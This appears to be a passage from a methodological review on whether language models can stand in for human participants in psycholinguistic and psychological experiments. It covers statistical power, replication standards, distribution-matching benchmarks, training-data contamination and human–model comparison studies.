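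Changing the names therefore produces systematic differences that repeated runs of one prompt do not. But these differences come from the model's associations with a title and a surname, and human studies of the game have not found consistent gender differences. A longer description of each simulated person could add more variation, but only a comparison with real people can show whether they vary in the same way.

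Sometimes the names make almost no difference. Aher and colleagues also asked 1,500 simulated participants general-knowledge questions, such as the melting point of aluminum in degrees Celsius. Human participants in an earlier study had given a median answer of 240, and the middle half of their answers spanned 532 degrees. With text-davinci-003, a newer model, most of the simulated participants gave exactly 660, the correct answer. The same happened with all ten questions. If every simulated participant gives the same answer, the correlation in the formula is 1, and 1,500 responses to a question provide no more information than one response.

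### Sampling many models

To find out how much models differ, researchers have to test many of them. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* tested 41 models from five families. A family is a group of models from the same developer that share features such as their training method.

In a typical passage, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta later moves it to the fridge. The passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the ...", and the right completion depends on whether David was there when Marta moved it. The study used 12 such scenarios, each in 16 versions. For every version, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the two locations, so each model contributed one fixed set of results, with no repeated runs. The human data came from 613 people, who each completed one passage.

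After correction for the number of tests, 14 of the 41 models were sensitive to whether the character had seen the move. The most accurate models favored the right location in 74.5 percent of the passages, while people were right 82.7 percent of the time. The effect was larger in people than in any model in the sample.

The researchers also examined the wording of the last sentence. People were more likely to name the original location after "David thinks the wine is in the ..." than after a sentence about where David looks for it. Most models showed the same tendency, and the human effect was at the 49th percentile of the model effects.

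Testing 41 models let the researchers conclude that learning from text alone might be enough to explain the effect of "thinks", but that none of these models showed a human-sized effect of what the character saw. From a single model, they could only have said whether its effect was larger or smaller than the human one.

Forty-one models are still not 41 independent participants. When the researchers compared the models' responses, models from the same family clustered strongly. Many of the models also came in pairs, a base model and a further-trained version of it. The formula for effective sample size gives a rough estimate of the effect if families take the place of items. With five equally large families of about eight models each, and a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the 41 models would be equivalent to about nine independent ones. Even the families are not fully independent,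 because developers train on much of the same public text.

A percentile also depends on which models are in the sample. Larger models tended to show a stronger effect of "thinks", so a sample with more large models would probably have placed the human effect below the middle. The researchers tested seven more models, most with around 70 billion parameters, and all were sensitive to what the character had seen. Including them would raise the share of sensitive models from 34 to about 44 percent. None of the seven was as accurate as people, so the finding that the human effect is unusually large depends less on the choice of models. However, the study left out the strongest commercial systems.

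Human samples can be unrepresentative too, but researchers can at least say which population they want to describe. The study acknowledges that nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would look like, and it limits its conclusions to the models it tested. Lin's workflow suggests using about 20 models for a stable estimate of how much models vary, and treats results from fewer than five as descriptions of those particular models. By this standard, the 12 experiments describe ChatGPT and Vicuna and cannot support general claims about language models.

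### Choosing the number of runs

Because a language model's responses are not all independent, Lin advises researchers to plan statistical power around the number of independent units, such as items, sessions or models, and to estimate the variation from a pilot study with the model they intend to use. For complicated designs, Lin recommends simulating the whole experiment many times to see how often it would detect the effect.

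A model's responses often vary less than people's, which can make a small effect look large. Suppose a change of wording raises average ratings by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations, and a study with two separate groups would need about 390 people in each for 80 percent power. If a model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the same shift is one standard deviation, and 17 responses per group would give the same power. A researcher who used the model's figures to plan a human experiment would recruit far too few people.

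To measure a model's average response, Lin suggests collecting responses until the estimate is precise enough, for example until the 95 percent confidence interval extends no more than 0.2 points either side of the mean on a five-point scale. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) uses a related approach. Its researchers repeatedly drew smaller samples from the data of 60 simulated participants per model and measured how the standard error changed with the number of participants and trials. They used the results to judge the size of their main study, but that study used different prompts, and they did not test whether the responses varied as much under the new wording.

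Lin considers preregistration especially important because model responses are cheap. A researcher who tries 20 independent versions of an experiment with no real effect has a 64 percent chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 percent level. The preregistration should therefore name the model, prompts, settings, unit of analysis, stopping rule and a few main tests. Prompts often need adjusting before they work, so Lin proposes registering the plan for developing them first and the final experiment later. Preregistration does not prevent every problem. Cai and colleagues preregistered their analyses, and one analysis still produced a standard error of 0.00.

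This advice is sensible but rests mostly on established statistics for human data. The workflow is a tutorial and includes no experiment showing that following it makes findings more reliable.

Researchers also disagree about what low variation means. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a formula for converting a human sample size into a number of model responses:

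model responses = human sample size × λ / (1 − |b| / Δ)²

Here λ is the variance of the model's responses divided by that of human responses, *b* is the model's average error, and Δ is the smallest difference the researcher wants to detect. In one example, a study that needs 175 human responses per condition needs 270 from the model, because the variance of the model's responses is 25 percent higher and its average error is a tenth of Δ. The required number falls when the model varies less than people, whereas Lin treats low variation as a warning sign. Lin's caution is better justified when the aim is to learn about people, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer has no variance. The formula does raise the required number as the model's error approaches Δ, but the researcher needs human data to estimate that error.

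Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) argue in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* that extra model responses can make conclusions about people worse. Suppose 40 percent of people would answer yes to a question, but the model answers yes 60 percent of the time. After 100 runs, an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval covers about 50 to 70 percent. After 10,000 runs it covers 59 to 61 percent, so the estimate looks far more certain even though it is still about 20 points too high.

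They solve this by limiting the number of model responses so that the interval stays wide enough to allow for the model's errors. They take similar questions for which human answers exist, calculate intervals from increasing numbers of model responses, and stop before the intervals miss the human averages too often. For yes/no questions, they interpret the resulting number as how many people the model is worth. That number depends on the topic as well as the model. They tested the method on opinion surveys and educational test questions. To use it, a psycholinguist would need human results from many similar experiments and would have to adapt it from single averages to differences between conditions.

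## What counts as a successful replication?

Cai and colleagues counted ChatGPT as reproducing 10 of 12 human patterns because those 10 differences were statistically significant and went in the same direction as in people. Requiring effects of similar size as well would have lowered the count, since some of ChatGPT's effects were reliably larger than those in people. The table lists the main standards from weakest to strongest.

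| Standard | What has to match | What a model can still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Which condition gets more of a given response | The difference may be chance |
| Statistical significance | The direction, in a difference too consistent to be chance | The effect may be far too large or too small |
| Same size | The difference between conditions | The overall rate of each response |
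| Same response distribution | The share of each response in each condition | Which items produce which responses |
| Same errors by item | The share of each response for each item | Which people give which responses |
| Individual answers | What a particular person answers on a particular trial | The reason for the answer |

A model that predicted every individual answer would also meet every standard higher in the table. But real matches are approximate, and approximately matching a strong standard does not guarantee that a model meets a weaker one. For example, a model can come very close to the human response distribution and still show no effect.

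### Significant effects and inflated ones

A model with no real effect will match the direction of the human result about half the time, so matching directions in six of 12 experiments would not be evidence of replication. Requiring significance removes most of these chance matches, but it is still a weak test when researchers can easily collect enough responses for a very small effect to reach significance.

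Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, applied this standard to 156 experiments from psychology and management, running each on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Depending on the model, 73 to 81 percent of the main effects replicated, but only 46 to 63 percent of the interactions did. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) covers 133 published findings about the effects of media. Its simulated participants reproduced 84 of the 111 main effects (76 percent) but only six of the 22 interactions (27 percent). Interactions are also harder to replicate in human studies, partly because detecting one takes more data.

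The models in the larger project also produced significant results for 68 to 83 percent of the effects that had *not* been significant in people, about the same as their success rate on the main effects. A significant effect in a model was therefore almost no evidence that people had shown one. The comparison is rough, because a replicated main effect also had to go in the right direction, and some of the original null results may have come from studies too small to detect a real effect. Cui and colleagues suggest that the models may simply give less noisy data, but warn that the models may also overestimate effects.

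The models' effects were two to three times as large as the human ones. This comparison used Fisher's *z*, which turns a correlation *r* into a number that is easier to average:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

A human effect of *r* = .20 has a *z* of about 0.20. Doubling that *z* gives an *r* of .38, and tripling it gives .54. Part of this inflation may occur because a model's responses vary so little. Researchers can check this by also reporting the raw difference between conditions, in percentage points or points on the rating scale.

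*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* examines whether the same statistical tests lead to the same conclusions on model data as on human data. In the human experiment, 522 people rated the accuracy of political news headlines from 0 to 10. About half of them saw a label giving an AI system's assessment of each headline. For every human rating, three models received a prompt with the headline, the label if the person saw one, the person's political affiliation, and any other available details about them, such as age.

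| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much higher people rated headlines that favored their own side than ones that favored the other side | 0.50 points | 0.43 | 0.18 | About 0 |
| Variance explained by the labels (partial η²) | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 16.8% |
| Correlation with how the labels changed human ratings of particular headlines | | .86 | .85 | .72 |

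The labels had a significant effect in people and in all three models, so every model passes that test. But the effect, as measured in the table, was more than 50 times as large in Llama as in people. Llama also showed no sign of political bias, although the paper's discussion says that all the models detected it. Its correlation of .72 would look respectable without the other two rows. GPT-5.2 was close to people on all three measures, but this is one experiment with one prompt wording.

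To test whether a model's effect is about the same size as the human one, researchers can decide in advance how large a discrepancy would matter, then check whether the confidence interval for the difference stays within that limit. A nonsignificant difference is not enough, because a small or noisy study will rarely find a significant one even when the effects differ. Suppose a researcher studying structural priming will accept a discrepancy of up to 5 percentage points. If the model's effect is 2 points larger than the human one, with a confidence interval from −10 to 14, the true discrepancy could still be too large. An interval from −1 to 4 would be sufficient because all of it falls within the 5-point limit.

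### Scoring the whole response distribution

Duan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built the humanlikeness benchmark (HLB), which scores how closely a model's response distribution matches the human one. They used ten of the 12 experiments that Cai and colleagues had adapted, leaving out the two on dialect. They also collected new human responses to the same materials, which fixed a major weakness of the earlier study.

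Each participant did only one trial from each experiment. The ten trials came in random order with four attention checks, and the session took about eight minutes. The researchers removed non-native speakers and anyone who failed the checks, rushed or did not finish, which left 1,905 of the 2,205 participants. On average, an item received between 24 and 96 human responses, depending on the experiment.

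The models also received one trial per run, and each gave 100 responses per item at its default settings. The paper describes 20 models, but its results table lists 21. A program coded all the answers. It agreed almost perfectly with human coders (κ = .993), but the researchers measured this agreement on the human responses, and models may phrase their answers differently.

The score depends on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. Let *P* be the human distribution for an item, *Q* the model's, and *M* the average of the two. The calculation first measures how far *P* and *Q* each are from *M*, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

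KL(P ‖ M) = sum over all responses of P × log₂(P / M)

humanlikeness = 1 − ½ [KL(P ‖ M) + KL(Q ‖ M)]

With base-2 logarithms, the score is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no response in common. HLB averages the scores over the items in each experiment, then over the ten experiments, and multiplies by 100.

The experiment on word-meaning priming shows how this works. After reading *post* in the sense of a job, 20 percent of people gave an associate of that meaning, compared with 52 percent of responses from Llama-3.1-70B. If the only categories are "job meaning" and "anything else", the average distribution *M* is 36 and 64 percent, and the calculation is:

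KL(people ‖ M) = 0.20 × log₂(0.20 / 0.36) + 0.80 × log₂(0.80 / 0.64) ≈ 0.088

KL(model ‖ M) = 0.52 × log₂(0.52 / 0.36) + 0.48 × log₂(0.48 / 0.64) ≈ 0.077

humanlikeness = 1 − ½ (0.088 + 0.077) ≈ 0.92

A model that gives the primed meaning more than twice as often as people do therefore still scores 92 out of 100. The published score for this model and experiment is 6.

Averaging over items cannot explain the gap. An item scores 0 only if all the people give one kind of response and the model always gives the other. People gave the job meaning 20 percent of the time and the model 52 percent, so at most 72 percent of the items could be complete opposites, and the average score could not fall below 28. The published score must therefore use finer categories than these two, perhaps by comparing the associated words themselves.

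Word-meaning priming has the lowest scores of the benchmark's ten experiments, from 2 to 26, which Duan and colleagues attribute to the models' much stronger priming. But in the two-way calculation, the difference between 20 and 52 percent lowers the score by only 8 points. Most of the other 86 points lost must reflect some other difference in the associates.

### A high score without an effect

After reading *post*, 20 percent of people gave a word associated with its job meaning, compared with 18 percent after reading *job*, so the human priming effect was 2 percentage points. A model that gave such a word 19 percent of the time after either would show no priming, yet it would be within one point of people in both conditions and score above 0.999 in each.

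The same thing can happen with large effects. Suppose people give a response 60 percent of the time in one condition and 40 percent in the other. The table shows how three invented models would score, first if the researcher scores each condition separately and averages the results, and then if they combine the conditions before scoring.

| Model | First condition | Second condition | Effect | Score, conditions separate | Score, conditions combined |
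|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Reversed effect | 40% | 60% | −20 points | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Human-sized effect, higher rates | 80% | 60% | +20 points | 0.968 | 0.970 |

The only model that replicates the human effect gets the lowest score either way. If the conditions are combined, a model with exactly the opposite effect gets a perfect score, because both it and people give the response half the time overall.

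Duan and colleagues do not say which of these methods they used. Their formula has one human and one model distribution per item, and they collected the 100 model responses for each item across its conditions. These details suggest, but don't prove, that they combined the conditions. Even if they kept the conditions separate, readers cannot tell from the scores which models reproduced the ten human effects. That would require the response rates in each condition, which the paper gives only for word-meaning priming, for people and one model.

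The scores are more useful as a measure of general resemblance. They ranged from 47.9 to 66.5, with Llama-3.1-70B scoring highest. More capable models did not reliably respond more like people. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 scored almost the same (58.6 and 58.3), although GPT-4o is more capable, and a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 beat both with 63.2. The first version of one Mistral model scored 62.8, but the third scored only 52.5.

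These numbers lack a human reference point. Two groups of people would score below 100 against each other because their response rates would differ by chance, especially with only 24 responses per item and many possible answers. Splitting the human sample in half and scoring one half against the other would show how high a score we could reasonably expect from a model. CogGym did this for its correlations.

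### The same effect with different mistakes

A model can also show a human effect while making mistakes that people rarely make. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models from 23 families for such cases, using 13 tasks on memory, attention, reasoning about other minds and confidence. For each task, the researchers compared the models' responses with published human data, broken down by condition and type of response. The battery contains no sentence-processing experiments, but this method would suit them.

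In the 2-back task, people see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Some letters are lures, meant to be easy to mistake for a match. Both people and models wrongly report a match more often for lures than for ordinary letters, so the models replicate the effect if only its direction counts. But the models also reported a match for 33 percent of the ordinary letters, compared with 7 percent for people, and they barely distinguished real matches from lures. Many of the models were hardly doing the task, but the excess of false matches was just as large among the 32 that passed a minimal test of whether they could do it.

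In the Stroop task, people name a color while ignoring a word that may name a different one. Both people and models made more errors when the word and the color conflicted, but accuracy fell by 37 percentage points for the models and 5 for people. On those trials, the models answered with the word itself 38 percent of the time, while people did so 4 percent of the time.

Hou and colleagues also list what they changed in each task so that a language model could do it. The table covers six of the 13 tasks.

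| Task | Changed for models | Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating digits | Digits stay visible; no timing | Accuracy forward minus accuracy backward | 5 points | 42 points |
| 2-back | Earlier letters and answers stay visible; no timing or practice | False matches for ordinary letters | 7% | 33% |
| Stroop | A written color label replaces colored ink; no timing | Extra errors when word and color conflict | 5 points | 37 points |
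| Learning a word list | The list stays visible; delays are only labels | Words gained with each repetition | +1.5 | −0.3 |
| Stories about false beliefs | Same stories; fixed scoring rules | Correct answers | 98% | 77% |
| General knowledge with confidence ratings | Same questions, each in both answer orders | How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 = not at all) | 0.71 | 0.57 |

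This list helps a reader judge which differences between models and people to take seriously. In the word-list task, the models recalled 13.5 of the 16 words on the first attempt, against 7.2 for people, and then failed to improve. The words were still in their context, so they had little to learn, and their flat learning curve is not evidence about how they learn. The false-belief stories were the same for people and models, so the 21-point gap is harder to attribute to the conversion to text. Still, the conversion cannot be ruled out as a cause of any of the differences, because the researchers did not give the text versions to people. They also took one response per step at a temperature of zero, so the battery cannot be used to compare response distributions within a model.

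The result for confidence depended on which output the researchers used. When they used the probabilities of the two answer options instead of the models' stated confidence, the probabilities separated right from wrong answers slightly *better* than people's ratings did (0.76, in the 41 models where they could make this comparison).

### Items and individuals

Comparing errors item by item is a stronger test than comparing averages, because a model has to get the same items wrong that people do. In the experiment on sounds and shapes, for example, Vicuna showed the human pattern on average but not word by word.

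This test needs precise human data. If half of all people would give a certain response to an item, the rate in a sample of 24 has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With 96 people, it is still about 5. Even a model that predicted the true rate for every item would correlate imperfectly with the observed rates, so researchers should estimate how high that correlation would be before they call a model's correlation low.

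Predicting each person's answer is harder still, and the highest achievable accuracy is often much lower. If 60 percent of people complete "The patient showed ..." with a PO structure, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand from the other 40 percent, no model can be right more than 60 percent of the time. Researchers can account for this by comparing a model's accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that simulated 1,000 people from long interviews. The simulations were 85 percent as accurate at reproducing a person's survey answers as that person was two weeks later. If people repeated 80 percent of their answers, the simulations would be correct 68 percent of the time. Psycholinguists could collect the same kind of baseline by testing participants twice.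 Researchers can also use Psych-201, a large collection of individual responses, to test predictions about individuals across many experiments.

### Replacing people and choosing what to test

How strict the standard should be depends on what a researcher wants to do with the model. Researchers often show that a model reproduces some human results and then use it in place of people for related questions. Hullman and colleagues argue that no amount of resemblance on the tested questions can justify this by itself.

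Their argument relies partly on *Large Language Models* (2024), in which Ludwig and colleagues work out when a model's outputs can replace human measurements in a statistical analysis. One requirement is that the model's training data must not include the relevant scenarios, since its accuracy on those would overstate its accuracy on new ones. The other is that replacing the human responses must not change the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. In an experiment, the model's errors must therefore not differ between experimental conditions.

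Small errors can violate the second condition. In Pickering and Branigan's priming experiment, people completed 47 percent of targets with a PO structure after a PO prime with the same verb and 29 percent after a DO prime, an effect of 18 points. Suppose a model is 3 points too high after PO primes and 3 points too low after DO primes. Its average error is zero and both rates look accurate, but its effect is 24 points, a third too large. With a 2-point effect like the one for *post*, one-point errors in opposite directions could double the effect or remove it.

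Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90 percent of cases correctly. An analysis using those labels was off by about 30 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. A researcher could rule out such errors by comparing the model with people on the question being studied, but would then already have the answer from people.

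A safer approach uses a smaller human sample to correct the model. In one version, called prediction-powered inference, the researcher collects human and model responses on the same trials, plus model responses on many more trials of the same kind:

combined estimate = human average + λ × (model average on the extra trials − model average on the shared trials)

Suppose people choose the PO structure 40 percent of the time, while the model predicts 55 percent on the same trials and 58 percent on the extra ones. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 40 + 0.5 × 3 = 41.5 percent. The model's 15-point overestimate cancels out because only the difference between its two averages enters the formula. The researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so if the model is useless, λ is near zero and the estimate stays close to the human average.

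The drawback of this safety is that the model contributes little. In a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 model responses to 10,000 human ones helped no more than adding 1,275 human responses would have. For many experiments, recruiting a few more people would be simpler.

A model used only to decide what to test next can meet a lower standard, because a later study with people can expose its mistakes. The worst outcome is a wasted experiment or a good idea that nobody pursues. Hullman and colleagues accept this use, but they doubt it will save as much effort as its supporters hope, because most hypotheses in exploratory research are wrong and the true effects are often small.

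Statistical significance in a model's results is a poor way to identify true hypotheses, as the figures from Cui and colleagues show. If ten of 100 hypotheses are true, and a model gives significant results for 77 percent of the true ones and 75 percent of the false ones, it will select about eight true hypotheses and 68 false ones. About one in ten of the selected hypotheses is true, the same proportion as before. The direction and relative size of effects may work better, though probably not for small effects. In one set of simulated social interactions, a model predicted the right direction for ten of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

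### When the human result does not replicate

All of these standards treat the human result as correct. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replications, using human data, of studies from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Most of the replications were large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect of the original size. Only 49 percent of the papers replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and showed the original pattern. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from .25 to .10.

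The researchers applied 12 other definitions of success, and the rate ranged from 29 to 75 percent. The lowest figure came from requiring the original effect to lie within the replication's confidence interval. The highest came from combining the original and new data and testing whether an effect remained, which counts the original result as evidence for its own replication. Studies that compare models with people also have to choose a definition, and their success rates mean little unless they state which one they used.

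If about half of published effects fail to appear in new groups of people, a perfect simulation of people should fail to show those effects too. The models tested by Cui and colleagues reproduced 73 to 81 percent of main effects, which may mean that their results match the published literature more often than people's do. The human and model replications covered different studies, so their rates are not strictly comparable, but a high replication rate does not necessarily mean that a model simulates people well.

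Comparing effect sizes is open to the same error. A model's effect of .10 would seem too small next to a published effect of .25, but .10 might be close to the true effect in people. If the original effects in Cui and colleagues' sample were inflated as much as those in the replication project, the models' effects would be roughly 5 to 7.5 times the true human effects, rather than two to three times.

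The replication project covered 58 psychology papers but did not single out psycholinguistics, where some effects are much better established than others. Dozens of studies support structural priming, so a model that lacks it differs from people. For a less certain effect, researchers need to collect new human data on the same items, as HLB did, and test whether they show the effect before using them as a standard. Duan and colleagues report no test of the human difference between 20 and 18 percent for *post*. If about half of the 1,905 participants saw each version, the standard error of that difference is about 1.8 points, even before allowing for variation between items. The imaginary model that answers 19 percent in both conditions would therefore be compatible with the human data.

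## What besides likeness to people can explain a match or a mismatch?

A model can reproduce a human result because its training text described the experiment, which makes it look more like people than it is. It can also miss a result because it could not handle the task, which makes it look less like people than it is. Extra conditions can often distinguish these cases from a real similarity or difference, but few replications include them.

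### Three kinds of contamination

Contamination is the presence of an experiment's materials or findings in a model's training text. Its effect on a result depends on what the text includes. In one experiment, for example, people match invented words with shapes. If the training text includes the *items*, it may say that *maluma* is round and *takete* is spiky. If it includes the *paradigm*, the general type of experiment, the model may recognize what the researcher is looking for. If it includes the *finding*, it may say which sounds people associate with round shapes, and the model can apply this to words that were not in the text.

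Learning from ordinary text is not contamination. For example, women's names in English end in vowels more often than men's do, and a model that learns this from novels and news reports has learned it from the language, as people do.

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four psychological questionnaires. When the most informative word was removed from each statement, such as "reserved" from "I see myself as someone who is reserved", GPT-5 supplied it 79 percent of the time and the average model 39 percent. The models were very good at identifying which trait a statement measures. When told to aim for a particular score, GPT-5 missed by an average of 0.1 points, while random answers would miss by at least 1.7.

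Han and colleagues treat all of this as evidence of contamination, but only the missing-word test depends much on remembering the wording, and even there a model can sometimes guess the word. Anyone who understands "reserved", for example, can connect it with extraversion. The results are still a reason for caution in replications, because a model that recognizes what a test measures can give the expected answers without having seen the items.

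Models seem to recall exact results poorly. In a memory test reported in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reported recalling 14 of 180 papers, but none of the effect sizes it gave was within 0.2 standard deviations of the published one. However, a model can pass most replications by recalling only the direction of an effect, and the test did not measure recall of direction separately.

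### Leaving out the published examples

Cai and colleagues checked for contamination in 11 of their 12 experiments. They reasoned that a model that had learned an effect from a paper would associate the effect with the examples printed there, so they removed those items and repeated the analysis. Most patterns held. In the experiment on words and shapes, removing *maluma*, *takete* and four other words reduced ChatGPT's effect from 30 to 22 percentage points, but the effect was still significant. The main exception was the trivia experiment, where the difference between *cat* and *mouse* was no longer significant.

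Cai and colleagues conclude that the models probably did not learn these effects explicitly in training. Their check, which removed example items, is too weak to support this. In eight of the 11 experiments, it removed only one to three items. Researchers often publish their full list of items in an appendix or online, so the remaining items may also have been in the training data. Removing examples also cannot show whether a model learned about the paradigm or the finding in training, since that would help with every item.

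The check should have been strongest in the experiments on *post* and *bonnet*, where it removed more than a third of the items. But most of the printed results for *post*, and all of Vicuna's for *bonnet*, are identical to those for the full set, including the standard errors. The paper probably repeats the original figures by mistake.

The twelfth experiment, on words such as *apartment* and *flat*, is better evidence because the human study had not yet come out, so there were no published examples to remove. Vicuna adjusted its words to its partner's dialect, as people do. It is unlikely to have learned this from the study's results, although earlier research had already described how speakers adapt their words to a listener.

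### Writing new items

*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) suggests three ways to deal with contamination. Researchers can search the training text if the developer has released it, use methods that detect whether a model has seen a particular passage, or choose materials that are very unlikely to have been in the training text.

*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) takes the third approach with an experiment on when people think someone has broken a rule. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent noisy interruptions, and a character can violate either the rule's wording or its purpose. The researchers wrote new stories that first appeared online after the models' training data ended. If a model treats old and new stories alike, it cannot simply be repeating memorized answers.

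Using new stories about rules is a much better test than removing a few examples, because none of the items can be familiar. But the stories still belong to a known paradigm and may produce a known finding. Artificial-language experiments like those that Ma and Xu adapted allow a stricter test. A researcher can invent a new vocabulary for every run and change which plural ending is regular, so that an answer remembered from the published study would be wrong.

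### Similar words with a different meaning

A model may also respond to a new sentence as if it were a familiar one that looks similar. Schröder and colleagues tested this with 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies. They changed the meaning of each scenario while keeping most of its words, sometimes changing only a single letter. After exclusions, 374 people in the United States rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

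The researchers gave the same task ten times to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained further on human responses from psychological experiments. The table shows four of the scenarios.

| Behavior | Change | People's average rating | GPT-4o mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard | To "shame" him → to "shave" him | −2.94 → +0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
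| Campaigning to release convicted prisoners | "Wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted | +2.60 → −1.35 | +3.86 → +3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill animals | "Stray cats" → "rats" | −2.78 → +1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Getting information from a wounded combatant | "Broke" his hand → "took" his hand | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

Every model's ratings correlated with people's at .97 or higher on the original scenarios, but at only .46 to .64 on the reworded ones. The rewording changed people's average rating of a scenario by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. Centaur was trained on human responses, but its ratings changed only slightly more than Llama's, so that training made little difference here.

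The evidence is weaker for Llama and Centaur than for the two GPT models. Schröder and colleagues also correlated each group's ratings of the reworded scenarios with its ratings of the originals. The correlation was .54 for people, .80 for Llama and .83 for Centaur, but neither model differed significantly from people after correction for multiple tests. In a second analysis, which compared regression lines, both models did respond to the rewording differently from people.

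Some of the new scenarios are also very strange. In one, a man prevents his wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens, and another involves an elderly mosquito at an elevator. People usually disagreed more about the reworded scenarios than about the originals, so some of the change in their average ratings may reflect confusion. A model might also have treated an odd word as a typo, much as readers repair "The mother gave the candle the daughter". The instructions said that strange words were not errors, but the models may not have followed them. The models also received example scenarios with ratings, which may have encouraged them to rely on familiar cases.

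A few emotive words can often predict a moral rating, so a model can do well on ordinary scenarios while ignoring the details. A near-perfect correlation on familiar items is therefore poor evidence about unfamiliar ones, which is just as relevant to ratings of sentences. But many psycholinguistic experiments depend on small details, and models often respond to them, as ChatGPT did to the verbs *feared* and *scared*. The moral ratings therefore do not show that models generally overlook small changes. All four models are also old by now, and stronger ones may notice a changed word more reliably.

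Centaur raises a related concern, because it predicts each choice from a record of the participant's earlier ones. Other researchers had found that it kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the earlier choices, so it might be continuing a pattern without using the task. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this in smaller models trained on the same data. They kept the choices but replaced the content of the stimuli and feedback with generic placeholders. By their measure, this removed 75.7 percent of what the models had learned and pushed their predictions below chance. These smaller models therefore did use the content, at least in experiments of the kinds they had been trained on.

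### Similar accuracy for a different reason

Sometimes a model does the task properly, but its success depends on different things from a person's. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) looked for such a difference in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*. They used the wug test, originally designed for children, in which people form the plural of an invented word such as *wug*.

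Pantelidou and colleagues made 30 new words in each of four languages by changing the first consonant of real words, as in *bocket* and *rospital*. They tested 40 native speakers of each language and six models, giving the models each word in a new conversation. BERT failed almost completely. The other five models did not differ significantly from people overall, although in English they did better than people.

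| | Spanish | English | Greek | Catalan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 95.7% | 84.8% | 94.8% | 90.9% |
| Models' accuracy, from best to worst | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Speakers | 488 million | 1.5 billion | 12 million | 8 million |
| Grammatical complexity score | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

The number of speakers of a language predicted the models' accuracy better than its grammatical complexity did. Spanish and Catalan are about equally complex, for example, but the models did much better in Spanish. Pantelidou and colleagues argue that accuracy depends mainly on how much text was available in each language, and that the models resemble human speakers only superficially.

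The first part of this conclusion is plausible but far from established. The researchers did not know how much text in each language the models had been trained on, so they used the number of speakers as a substitute. They also had only four languages, and their best-fitting analysis combined the number of speakers, complexity and the interaction between them. With the baseline, that analysis has four adjustable numbers, which is enough to match almost any four averages.

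The second part does not follow, even if the first is right. A child growing up in Catalonia hears plenty of Catalan, no matter how few people speak it elsewhere, while a model may have seen relatively little. People who had heard little Catalan would probably make more mistakes too. So the result may reflect a difference in experience rather than in how people and models form plurals.

People and models both gave *sungi* as the plural of *sungus*, by analogy with *fungus*, and the researchers counted this as an error. But only people made typing errors or replaced an invented word with a real one, such as *fomputer* with *computer*. People and models can therefore have similar accuracy even though some of the human errors are slips that reveal little about knowledge of plurals.

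### Competence hidden by performance

A failure does not prove that a model lacks an ability. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies linguists' distinction between knowledge (competence) and its use (performance) to machines. For example, a person who says "I swimmed yesterday" may still know that the correct form is "swam."

Firestone takes the main examples from research on infants and animals. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When researchers measured where babies looked instead, the babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float, which suggests they expected the objects to fall. Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the evidence for a difference. Chimpanzees cannot produce the sounds of English, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign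 language. Nim learned some signs but not the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees and people really differ in their capacity for language.

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, mostly using examples from image recognition. Researchers can give machines human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or give each a different task that measures the same ability. One image classifier made a bizarre-looking error when it labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the classifier more often than chance. In language experiments, researchers have weakened a model's memory of earlier words and given people only a single trial.

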